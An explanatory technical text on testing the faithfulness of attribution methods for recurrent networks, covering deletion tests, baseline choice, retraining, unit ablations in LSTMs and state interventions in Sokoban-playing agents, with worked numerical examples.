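The experimenter first runs the network on the intact sequence and computes the relevance of every input. They then replace the highest-ranked input with a neutral value, run the network again and record the output. They continue down the ranking without recomputing the relevances. Plotting the output against the share of inputs removed gives the deletion curve. If $p_k$ is the output after $k$ of $n$ removals, the area under the curve is

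$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{p_k + p_{k+1}}{2}$$

A small area means that the output fell early, so the top-ranked inputs mattered.

Suppose a recurrent unit halves its state at each step and adds the new input, $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t$, and the output is $\sigma(h_5)$. For the inputs 0, 8, −4, 4 and 1, the state is 0, 8, 0, 4 and then 3, so the output is σ(3) = 0.953. After the halving, the inputs contribute 0, 1, −1, 2 and 1 to the final state. If a method ranked the inputs by these contributions, the fourth would be deleted first, followed by the second and fifth, which are tied, then the first, and finally the third.

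| Input just removed | None | Fourth | Second | Fifth | First | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Output | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.500 |

The area is 0.499. This number means little on its own because it depends on the sequence and the network. The average over all 120 possible orders is 0.749, so the ranking is much better than a random one. Removing the most recent input first gives 0.668, which is also better than random and requires no knowledge of the network.

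The output rises again at the end because the third input counted against the class. Removing the inputs from least to most relevant gives an area of 0.905. The score that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used for Mamba is the difference between these two areas, which is 0.406 here.

### Up to three words from a film review

Arras and colleagues ran a deletion test on a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each sentence in both directions. The model classifies sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy. They deleted one, two or three words from each of the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, then joined up the rest. Setting those words' vectors to zero instead gave similar results.

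They computed all relevances for the true class. For sentences the LSTM had classified correctly, they removed the words with the highest relevance first, which should lower the accuracy. For misclassified sentences, they removed the words with the lowest relevance first. Words with negative relevance are evidence against the true class, so removing them should correct some of the mistakes.

They rescaled the change in accuracy so that random removal scores 0 and occlusion based on class probabilities scores 100. For example, if random removal lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points and occlusion lowered it by 40, a method that lowered it by 25 would score 50.

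| Method | Highest relevance first | Lowest relevance first |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, squared | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half each | −3 | 3 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Occlusion, raw class score | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |

The standard deviations in the first column are as high as 16 points, so the differences among the four best methods mean little. The squared gradient does worse than random in the second column because it is never negative. It gives its lowest scores to words that hardly matter, such as "the", whereas random deletion sometimes removes a word that caused the mistake.

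Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it computes relevance in almost the same way as the test measures success. When the test removes a single word, occlusion has effectively already measured the effect of removing each one. Its lead therefore doesn't show that it is more faithful in general. It also failed on subtraction, where the correct relevances were known.

A score of 100 isn't the maximum either, because in a review with both "superb" and "excellent", a method that ranked both words highly could do better than occlusion once two words are deleted.

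The two versions of occlusion perform differently because one uses logits and the other uses probabilities. Suppose a misclassified sentence has a logit of 1 for the true class and 2 for the wrong one. Removing word A changes them to 1.5 and 3, and removing word B changes them to 0.9 and 0.5. Occlusion on the true class's logit gives A a relevance of −0.5 and B a relevance of 0.1, so it removes A first, which makes the mistake worse. Occlusion on the probability removes B first, which corrects the classification.

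LRP and contextual decomposition also explained the logit here. LRP scored 49, almost the same as occlusion on the logit (50), so its gap from 100 probably comes more from explaining the logit than from the quality of its explanations. Applying LRP to the difference between the logits of the true and predicted classes would make the comparison fairer.

### Hospital records

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran two deletion tests of their method, FIT, on MIMIC-III. A recurrent network used 8 vital signs, 20 laboratory measurements and basic facts such as age to predict whether a patient would die in the next 48 hours. In one test they removed the 5% of observations with the highest relevance across all patients, and in the other they removed the top 50 for each patient. They replaced each removed value with the previous measurement.

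The test measured how far the area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell when the inputs ranked most relevant were deleted. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, repeated both tests on a GRU with 200 units and an AUC of 0.81, adding Dynamask and their own method, WinIT. WinIT scores a reading by comparing the effect of deleting it and the later readings of the same variable with the effect of deleting only the later ones. If deleting the heart rate from hour 10 to hour 15 changes the predicted risk at hour 15 by 0.30, and deleting it from hour 11 to hour 15 changes that risk by 0.05, the reading at hour 10 scores 0.25. A generative model fills in the deleted values, and WinIT averages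 the scores over a window of later predictions.

| Method | Tonekaboni and colleagues: top 5% | Top 50 | Leung and colleagues: top 5% | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Occlusion with random values | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.047 | 0.067 |
| FIT | 0.046 | 0.133 | 0.066 | 0.073 |
| Dynamask | – | – | 0.068 | 0.082 |
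| WinIT | – | – | 0.098 | 0.099 |

WinIT's fall of 0.099 takes the GRU about a third of the way to chance level. FIT's fall was larger, at 0.133, but Tonekaboni and colleagues ran that test only on patients whose predicted risk had changed by more than 0.85. This selection favors FIT, which scores observations by how much they change the prediction. On a second task, predicting the use of ventilators and of drugs that raise blood pressure, deleting FIT's top 50 observations lowered the AUC by 0.050, and five other methods lowered it more.

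Leung and colleagues also tested delayed effects, which FIT does not count, on artificial series in which a spike changes the label. FIT's area under the precision-recall curve for finding the spike was 0.803 when the label changed at once and 0.002 when it changed two steps later. WinIT scored at least 0.996 in both cases. Delayed effects may therefore explain part of WinIT's lead on the hospital records.

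The deletion rule may explain another part. In the tests above, removing one observation also overwrites every later value of the same measurement, because later readings would reveal much of the same information. Removing an observation at hour 2 of 48 overwrites 47 values, while removing one at hour 47 overwrites 2. Leung and colleagues point out that this favours methods that highlight early hours. Integrated gradients mostly highlights late ones, probably because the gradient fades toward earlier hours.

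They tried two alternatives. One stops overwriting when the measurement has moved by more than a standard deviation, and the other also fixes the total number of overwritten values. Both changed how the gradient methods compared with FIT and occlusion, but WinIT still came first. With the first alternative, WinIT's top 50 lowered the AUC by 0.076 instead of 0.099.

WinIT's score is also based on deleting a measurement over a run of hours, so it resembles this test just as occlusion resembles the deletion of words. Its lead over Dynamask nearly disappears if the measure is the change in predicted risk instead of the AUC. Deleting the top 50 observations changed the predicted risk by an average of 0.079 for WinIT and 0.076 for Dynamask, each with a standard deviation of 0.004.

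### Zero, the average or an hour ago

A deletion test's result can depend entirely on the value that replaces the deleted input. For example, a linear risk score might add 0.1 per degree of temperature, 0.01 per heartbeat per minute and 0.2 per unit of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The last three columns show how much the score falls when each value replaces the current reading.

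| Measurement | Now | An hour ago | Average | Fall with zero | Fall with the average | Fall with an hour ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 38.5 | 38.5 | 37 | **3.85** | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Heart rate | 120 | 118 | 80 | 1.20 | **0.40** | 0.02 |
| Lactate | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | **0.40** |

Each replacement makes a different measurement the most important, even though the model is linear and completely known. Zero is a poor choice here, since no patient has a temperature of 0°C. The other two are both sensible, but the average shows why this patient's risk is higher than a typical patient's, while carrying the last value forward shows why it has risen in the past hour. A method that uses the average as its baseline will tend to do well in a test that replaces inputs with the average.

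Menadjiev and colleagues found such a reversal on synthetic series with convolutional networks. They measured how well each method's ranking matched the effect of removing whole regions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and a random ranking would score 0. Integrated gradients scored 0.568, the best of all the methods, when they replaced the regions with a neutral filler, but −0.288 when they used realistic generated signal instead.

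### A record that no patient could have

The main objection to deletion tests, raised by Sundararajan and colleagues, is that a sequence with inputs removed may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, carrying a heart rate forward from hour 2 gives the patient exactly the same pulse for almost two days. Researchers have proposed three remedies, but each introduces its own problem.

Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to retrain the network after the removal, a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). *MIMIC-IF* (2021) applies it to models that predict mortality from hospital records. For each attribution method, the paper replaces the top-ranked 10% of every patient's inputs with training-set averages, in both the training and the test records, then trains a new model and measures its performance on the altered test records. It repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on up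 to 100%.

The new model's training data includes the averages, but the test now measures what a new model can learn from the remaining data. Suppose the original LSTM used the heart rate at 10 a.m. and ignored the almost identical one at 11 a.m. A faithful heatmap highlights the 10 a.m. reading. When that reading is removed, the new model learns to use the 11 a.m. reading and performs just as well, so the faithful heatmap gets a bad score.

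Retraining can also give misleading results because the choice of which inputs to delete can reveal the original model's prediction. If a method highlights lactate in patients predicted to die and temperature in everyone else, the high-risk patients will all have exactly average lactate in the altered data. The new model can learn this pattern, so its accuracy may stay high even though the removed readings mattered.

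*Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) reports the opposite test, keeping the important inputs and removing the rest. The model is an LSTM that predicts death in hospital from 76 features over 48 hours. The paper's method, TIME, selected 31 features and a window of hours for each. An LSTM retrained on only these inputs had an AUC of 0.836, almost the same as the original's 0.838. Twenty models trained on random selections of 31 features and windows had an average AUC of 0.801, with a standard deviation of 0.015.

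TIME's selection was therefore better than a random one. But performance fell by only 0.037 even with a random selection, which shows that much of the information in these records is duplicated. The original LSTM may therefore have relied on quite different inputs from the retrained one.

A second remedy is to keep the original network and draw the replacements from the data distribution. FIT and WinIT do this when they compute their scores, using recurrent generators trained on the same kind of records. But a good generator can restore the information the experimenter wanted to remove. If the heart rate changes slowly, the generator can predict the deleted reading almost exactly from the hour before. The network's output then barely changes, and the reading looks irrelevant however heavily the network relies on it.

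A poor generator brings back the original problem. Menadjiev and colleagues checked how often real values fell within the ranges their generator predicted. The largest gap between actual and expected frequencies ranged from 0.23 to 0.40, where 0 would be perfect. The generator was badly calibrated on the datasets where their explanations scored highest, so a high score in such a test is weak evidence that the replacements were realistic.

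Oublal and colleagues remove learned components instead of single time steps, then decode the remaining components into a new series. Their score compares the network's output on the original series with its output on the decoded one, so any decoding error adds to the score even when the removed components had no effect. They train the decoder to keep the network's output the same when nothing is removed, which should limit this error. Comparing the network's outputs on two decoded series, one with the components and one without, would largely eliminate it.

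Turbé and colleagues (2023) use the third remedy, removing inputs at random during training so that gaps are not new to the network when it is tested. This takes less compute than ROAR, since one network can serve for every attribution method and every share of removed inputs. If the experimenter explains this network, the explained network and the tested network are also the same.

A network trained with random gaps in its inputs may work differently from one trained normally. If two sensors always show the same value, an ordinary LSTM can rely on either of them, but one that often loses a sensor in training is more likely to learn to use both. In that case, a good result for the network trained with gaps doesn't transfer to an LSTM already in use at a hospital. Random gaps also tend to be scattered, whereas deleting the top-ranked inputs may remove twenty neighbouring hours at once, a pattern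 the network might never have seen in training.

### TimeSHAP and its old events

TimeSHAP uses deletion to compute the relevances themselves. It treats each event in a sequence as a player and estimates its Shapley value. An event is everything that arrives at one time step, such as all the details of a bank transfer. TimeSHAP samples combinations of present and absent events, replacing the absent ones with baseline values. It can also treat a feature, such as the amount transferred, as a single player across all events.

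A sequence of 100 events has about $10^{30}$ subsets, so TimeSHAP groups old events into a single player when their joint relevance is small. If the oldest 80 events form one player, there are 21 players and about two million subsets, and a sample of the same size covers a much larger share of them. Grouping suits a network that gradually forgets old events, but it can hide important ones. If one old event raises the output by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, the group's relevance is about zero, and neither event appears in the explanation.

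Other researchers' deletion tests of TimeSHAP have produced mixed results. In Menadjiev and colleagues' comparison, TimeSHAP scored 0.550 on synthetic series when a neutral filler replaced the deleted inputs and −0.303 when generated signal did. On electrocardiograms, where the choice of filler mattered less, it scored 0.440 with the neutral filler and 0.591 with generated signal. TimeSHAP itself fills absent events with fixed values, so the neutral filler should suit it, yet it did better with generated signal on the electrocardiograms. The tested networks were convolutional, so the results don't show how well TimeSHAP explains the recurrent models it was designed for.

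### Forecasts and a random control

Deleting past values can change a forecast either because those values were important or because the gap makes the input unusual. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues compared removing the top-ranked values with removing random and lowest-ranked ones as controls.

They report the share of future steps that passed this test, the cumulative effect on the forecast as more top-ranked values are deleted, and the difference between that effect and the effect of deleting the lowest-ranked values. The table shows the results for the electricity-transformer data (ETTh1) and the weather data.

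| Method | ETTh1: steps passed | Effect | Gap | Weather: steps passed | Effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.9% | 0.115 | 0.002 | 7.4% | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| Attention weights | 21.8% | 0.229 | −0.087 | 54.2% | 0.092 | −0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8% | 0.277 | 0.193 | 48.5% | 0.067 | 0.048 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1% | 0.393 | 0.343 | 64.8% | 0.071 | 0.060 |

The attention weights show why the control is necessary. On the weather data, removing the values they rank highest has a larger effect than removing the top-ranked values of any other method in the table, but removing the values they rank lowest has a slightly larger effect still. Without the control, attention would look like the best method, although its ranking is no better than a random one. Attention still passes on more than half of the future steps, perhaps because the pass rate counts every step equally,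 while a few steps with large changes can dominate the gap.

Random removal is still an imperfect control because it leaves many small gaps, while a ranking that favours recent values leaves one long gap at the end of the series. The long gap may disturb the network more, regardless of what the missing values were. Removing a block of the same length from elsewhere in the series would be a better control. All these figures are for the transformer MOMENT, not an LSTM forecaster.

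### Is one score per input enough?

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that common attribution methods fail on time series because neighbouring values depend on each other. Its main example has two past values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where $x_2$ is a multiple of $x_1$ plus noise. Suppose the multiple is 0.5 and there are two forecasts, $f_1 = x_2$ and $f_2 = x_2 - x_1$. Only $f_2$ uses $x_1$ directly.

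We can now score $x_1$ by how much knowing it changes the expected forecast. Raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the expected $x_2$ by 0.5, which raises the expected $f_1$ by 0.5 and changes the expected $f_2$ by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The changes are the same size, so we can't tell from a score based on size which model uses $x_1$.

The calculation is correct, but many attribution methods don't work this way. Occlusion changes $x_1$ but not $x_2$, so it gives $x_1$ a relevance of exactly zero in $f_1$. In the paper's experiment, TimeSHAP also gives $x_1$ zero for the model that ignores it and 0.22 for the one that uses it. Integrated gradients gives 0.00 and 0.40.

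These methods fail only in a second example, where $x_2$ is *exactly* half of $x_1$ and the model is $f_3 = x_2 + c(x_2 - 0.5x_1)$ for some constant $c$. The term in brackets is zero for all real data, so $f_3$ and $f_1$ make the same forecasts on that data. Under the paper's criterion, $x_1$ should get zero relevance in both models, but TimeSHAP gives it 0.11 in $f_3$ and integrated gradients gives it 0.20.

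It is debatable whether that is an error, since the model $f_3$ does compute something from $x_1$, and a deletion test would detect it. The paper also requires that an input get relevance only if it still affects the forecast when all the other inputs are known. But if $x_2$ is exactly half of $x_1$, knowing $x_1$ also fixes $x_2$, so both inputs should get zero relevance even though the forecast depends on them.

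The paper describes FIT, WinIT and Dynamask as the most promising methods because they give $x_1$ a score of zero in both $f_1$ and $f_3$. However, FIT and WinIT also give it zero in $f_2$, which does use $x_1$, and Dynamask gives it only 0.01 there. A method that always returned zero would also be right about $x_1$ in two of the three models.

The paper proposes replacing ordinary heatmaps with a table that gives a separate score for each combination of past series, forecast series and time lag. This is useful when there are several series because it separates effects on different forecasts. With only one series, though, the table still has one score per past value, like a heatmap. It also can't show whether two past values reinforce or replace each other, and the paper leaves open how to compute scores that meet its own requirements.

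The broader worry about single scores is still justified. To measure how two inputs work together, one can compare removing both with removing each alone:

$$I_{12} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1}) - f(x_{\setminus 2}) + f(x_{\setminus 1,2})$$

Here $x_{\setminus 1}$ is the sequence without input 1. If "superb" or "excellent" alone is enough for an output of 1, and removing both gives 0, then $I_{12}$ = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The negative value shows that each word can replace the other, which can't be seen from occlusion because it gives both words a score of 0. For the two-step LSTM unit at the beginning, $I_{12}$ is only −0.011, so scoring each input separately loses very little.

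Doing this for every pair takes a lot of computation. A hospital record with 28 measurements over 48 hours has 1,344 inputs and 902,496 pairs. Grouping the hours into blocks of six reduces this to 24,976 pairs, which is feasible for a single patient. It also avoids scoring neighbouring hours as if they were independent.

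## Removing or changing units inside the network

Deletion tests change the network's input. To test a claim about an internal unit, such as "this cell tracks quotation marks", the experimenter has to change the unit itself.

### Cells that follow quotes and line lengths

The best-known claims of this kind come from *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the value of a single memory cell. One cell started high on each line and fell with every character until the line ended, so it seemed to measure the line's length. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose as the code's indentation deepened. In training, the gradient reached back only 100 characters, yet the quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about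 230 characters.

This is good evidence that the cell contains information about quotation marks, but it doesn't show that the network uses the cell. Suppose an LSTM has two cells that both switch on inside quotes, and every weight leading out of the second one is zero. The coloured text would look the same for both, but removing the second wouldn't change the network's output. Coincidences are also likely when someone looks through hundreds of cells for any recognisable pattern.

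Readable cells may also be a small part of the network. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that each word changes almost every hidden unit and that a single unit can respond strongly to many words. They describe a unit by how much its value changes, on average, when the network reads a given word. This method describes every unit, including those with no obvious pattern, but it still doesn't show what the unit affects.

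### A step and a sine wave

Hasani and colleagues tried to predict how much a network depends on each cell from the way the cell behaves on its own. They took one cell at a time out of a trained LSTM, with its input weight and the recurrent weight from its own output, and fed it two artificial signals, a step (0 for half the sequence and 1 for the rest) and a sine wave. They recorded the cell's output $y_t$ for the input $x_t$ and computed five measures.

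| Measure | Signal | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Output change | Step | Final output minus initial output |
| Settling time | Step | Time from the jump until the output is within a 90% window of its final value |
| Amplitude | Sine wave | Size of the output's swing |
| Frequency | Sine wave | The frequency at which the output has most power |
| Correlation | Sine wave | $\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(y_t - \bar{y})$ |

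Hasani and colleagues don't divide the last measure by the spread of the two signals, so it isn't a correlation in the usual sense. It can exceed 1 and grows with the amplitude.

When the input to the two-step unit from the beginning jumps from 0 to 1, its output rises to 0.293, 0.432 and 0.478, and eventually settles at a fixed point of 0.500. Its output change is therefore 0.500, and its settling time is three steps if settling means reaching 90% of the final value. If the input drops from 0 to −1 instead, the output settles at −0.339 and takes 17 steps to meet the same criterion, because a negative input almost closes the input gate. Inputs rescaled to a mean of zero are often negative, so testing only an upward step can mislead about a cell's speed.

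Hasani and colleagues expected cells with a large amplitude, or a large output change in either direction, to contribute most to the network's output. To test this, they trained LSTMs with 128 cells on four datasets and switched off one cell at a time. They measured the misclassification rate for the two classification tasks (handwritten digits and the secondary structure of proteins) and the mean absolute error for the two regression tasks (the S&P 500 and carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa). The table gives the mean and spread of three measures over each network's cells, and the pattern Hasani and colleagues describe for the ablations.

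| Network | Settling time | Output change | Amplitude | Cells whose removal raised the error most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential MNIST | 6.96 ± 4.08 | −0.04 ± 0.58 | 0.73 ± 0.30 | Those with a large output change or amplitude |
| Protein structure | 7.96 ± 6.65 | 0.08 ± 0.54 | 0.68 ± 0.22 | None, as the average effect was constant |
| S&P 500 | 5.62 ± 1.73 | 0.02 ± 0.16 | 0.31 ± 0.05 | Those at both ends of the output-change ranking, and the few with the largest amplitude |
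| Carbon dioxide | 5.65 ± 1.64 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.27 ± 0.04 | Those with a large output change or amplitude |

The mean frequency was close to 10 in every network except the one for share prices, where it was 2.86. The mean correlation was 0.03 in both regression networks, 0.17 for the digits and 2.07 for the proteins.

### How well do the predictions hold up?

Hasani and colleagues compare prediction with ablation by sorting the cells by amplitude or output change and plotting a moving average of the change in error. They don't report a correlation between the predicted and measured importance of single cells, so it's hard to say how well the two match. Smoothing can also make noise look like a trend. If the window were 20 cells, 128 cells would give only about six independent averages, and in pure noise the highest of the six would fall at one end of the curve or the other a third of the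 time. A rank correlation over all 128 cells would be more informative, and someone could compute it because the code is public.

Isolating the cell removes much of what determines its behaviour. In the network, its gates also receive the outputs of the other 127 cells, which can keep a gate closed when the artificial signal alone would open it. The five measures also leave out the weights leading out of the cell. A cell that swings by 0.7 but has an output weight of 0.01 directly adds 0.007 to the output, while a cell that swings by 0.3 with a weight of 1 adds 0.3. A simple baseline would be to multiply each cell's usual range on real data by its output weight.

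For the protein network, Hasani and colleagues predicted that all cells would matter about equally, and the ablation curve was flat. This is weak evidence, because the curve would also be flat if the measures were unrelated to importance or if the cells duplicated one another. The misclassification rate is also too crude to detect small effects.

It also isn't clear why the prediction for proteins was flat. The cells in the protein network differ in amplitude and output change almost as much as those in the digit network, where ablating some cells reportedly had dramatic effects. The carbon dioxide network has the most uniform amplitudes of the four, yet its cells with larger amplitudes reportedly matter more. Without a rule for how much variation counts as flat, almost any ablation result could agree with the prediction.

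The paper also contradicts itself on speed. The text says the protein network's cells settle fastest, but in the table that network has the longest mean settling time. The spread is wide, at 6.65, so some cells could be very fast, and the text may be referring to those. The ablations don't test settling time. The evidence for it is a picture of a 64-cell network reading one handwritten 6, in which the cells with short settling times react earlier.

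A further experiment varied network size from 32 to 320 cells. The amplitude fell roughly in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ cells, while the settling time stayed fairly constant except in the protein network, which was overfitting. If each cell's contribution shrinks as the network grows, switching off one cell at a time will reveal less in larger LSTMs.

### Two units that do the same job

Ablation can also miss a unit that the network uses. Suppose units $u$ and $v$ both switch from 0 to 1 inside quotation marks, and the network's probability of a closing quote is $\sigma(10u + 10v - 5)$. With both units on, the probability is almost exactly 1. Removing either one lowers it to 0.993, and removing both lowers it to 0.007. An experimenter who removes one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the output. Deleting input words one at a time causes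 the same problem when the input contains both "superb" and "excellent".

Trained LSTMs can contain units with overlapping roles. *LSTMVis* (2016) introduced a tool for finding units that are active over a chosen stretch of text. In its example, an LSTM is trained on strings of brackets and digits, where each digit must equal the number of brackets still open, up to four. When the user selects a stretch where four brackets are open, the tool finds several hidden units that are active throughout it. This evidence comes only from activations, but it suggests that removing one of those units might have little effect.

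Testing all pairs would catch the example with $u$ and $v$. A network of 128 cells has 8,128 pairs, few enough to test, but three units could also share a function. It is more practical to hypothesize which units work together, remove them as a group, and compare the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size.

### Two units for singular and plural

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, used this approach along with single ablations. They studied a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. As in the verb test of Poerner and colleagues, the task is to choose the right number for a verb, in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets". An answer is correct if the network assigns the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so random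 guessing would score 50%.

They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured accuracy on 600 generated sentences for each combination of structure and number. Only two units, 776 and 988, consistently reduced accuracy on the hardest sentences to about chance when set to zero. The table shows accuracy in percent, and a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Words before the verb | Intact | Without 988 | Without 776 |
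|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | 54.0 | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | 82.0 | – |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | – | 63.7 |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | – | 79.2 |

This is much stronger evidence than a general rise in error. Removing unit 988 lowers accuracy only for singular subjects, and removing unit 776 lowers it only for plural ones, whereas general damage to the network should lower accuracy for both. Accuracy on short plural sentences hardly changes when unit 776 is removed, so the removal does not simply make the network favour singular verbs.

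The units' activity also fits this role. Unit 988 stores the subject's number when the subject is singular, keeps its forget gate open until the verb, and nearly closes its input gate to the nouns in between. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. Both units' output weights have opposite signs for singular and plural verbs, as expected if the units help choose the verb's form. Lakretz and colleagues replicated their key findings in networks trained from other random starting points and with other settings.

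Generated sentences were important for finding both units. On a set of sentences from real text, removing the plural unit, 776, lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit, 988, made little difference. With natural text alone, the researchers might have missed the singular unit.

For simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", ablating any single unit did little harm, which suggested that other units also store the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe to read this number from the network without units 776 and 988. The probe worked well until a noun of the opposite number appeared, after which it was wrong almost every time. The remaining units evidently store the number of the most recent noun, which is enough when no other noun comes between the subject and the verb.

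They then identified ten of these short-range units and removed all ten at once, both alone and together with the two long-range units. In each of the easier tasks, accuracy fell significantly more than it did for 1,000 random groups of the same size. Testing units one at a time would have missed these ten, and without the random groups, we couldn't tell whether removing any ten units would do as much harm.

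Lakretz and colleagues suggest that unit 1150 controls when the two long-range number units, 776 and 988, hold on to a number. Its activity stays positive from the subject to the verb and then drops sharply. Its weights to the number units push their forget gates open and their input gates shut, and these weights are far larger than most others. Removing 1150 together with other units that track sentence structure lowered accuracy on most of the tasks with an intervening noun, compared with removing random groups of units. But when the researchers removed each unit on its own, 1150 did not stand out as 776 and 988 did. The evidence that it controls them is therefore mainly its activity and weights.

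A more direct test would be to make unit 1150 negative just before "cars" in "the boy near the cars". If the unit controls the number units, they should replace the singular with the plural, and the network should wrongly predict "greet". A prediction of this particular mistake is less likely to be right by accident than a prediction that accuracy will fall in general.

### Changing the route in Sokoban

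Researchers have run such tests on recurrent agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable. The agents, called DRC, have three LSTM layers with 32 values, or channels, for each square of the board. They update these layers three times before every move. Because each square has its own values, an experimenter can change what the network stores about one square without changing the others.

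Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained probes to predict the agent's future behaviour from its internal state. For example, one probe predicts the direction in which a box will leave a given square. To test whether the agent uses this information, they changed the state $h$ just enough to raise the probe's score for a different direction to a chosen value $\alpha$. With $p$ for the probe's weights, the new state is

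$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

If $h$ is (1, 0), $p$ is (3, 4) and $\alpha$ is 10, the score starts at 3 and has to rise by 7. The formula adds 7/25 of $p$ to $h$, which changes $h$ to (1.84, 1.12) and the score to 10. For the direction probes, they also set the scores of the other options to zero.

The test used difficult levels from a standard collection. The table shows how well each probe predicted behaviour (F1) and how often the change produced the intended action, both in percent. In the best case, a change counts as successful if any one of the alternative actions works without obviously getting a box stuck.

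| What the probe predicts | Prediction | Intended action, average | Intended action, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but using it to change the state almost never changes the agent's behaviour. Being able to read information from a network with a probe therefore doesn't show that the network uses it, just as colouring text by a quote cell's activation doesn't show that the network uses the cell. The changes for the next box were set to a higher score ($\alpha = 40$) than those for the box directions ($\alpha = 30$) but had far less effect, which helps rule out the possibility that any large change to the state would alter the agent's behaviour.

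The average of 49.3% is lower than one might expect if the box directions are the agent's plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the agent resists pushes that would make the level unsolvable, and that changing one square leaves contradictory information on the others. When they stopped changing the state, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

### Random changes can work too

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried to change a whole route instead of one action. They designed levels with a short route to the goal, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added a probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the first step of the long route. They counted the change as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long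 route.

As a control, they repeated this with randomly initialised probes scaled to a similar size. The table shows success rates in percent, with standard deviations over five random probes.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probe | Random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
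| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

In most cases random changes succeeded about 30% of the time. There are only two routes, so any change that disturbs the network's information about the short one may send the agent along the other. The 56.2% for the box's route in the first layer is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if random changes always failed, but the 80.6% in the third layer is convincing. The large standard deviations show that some random probes worked much better than others, so five is a rather small sample.

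Bush and colleagues made the 200 examples of each type of level by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The network doesn't treat rotated boards identically, so the copies add some information, though less than 200 separate designs would.

### Reading the channels directly

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) made the probes largely unnecessary in a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 contain parts of the planned path. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which a box will move right.

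To test this grouping, they erased each channel's memory from the previous step and let the network recompute its value from the current board and the other channels. This is gentler than holding the channel at zero because it keeps the channel's immediate response to the board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. To check whether the larger number of path channels caused this difference, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels. This lowered the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels explains only a small part of the difference.

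Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the channels to make the agent choose a different action. Changing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for the earlier box probe. For the agent's own movements, changing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. So the network did use information about the agent's direction, and the poor result in 2024 was partly due to the probe itself. They explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the useful ones. An intervention may therefore fail because the experimenter changed the wrong thing, even if the network uses the information.

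The highest scores, 99.7% and 98.9%, came from channels that contain only the next action. These channels sit just before the output, so changing them is close to choosing the action directly. Their scores are therefore less informative about how the agent plans than the lower score for the box channels.

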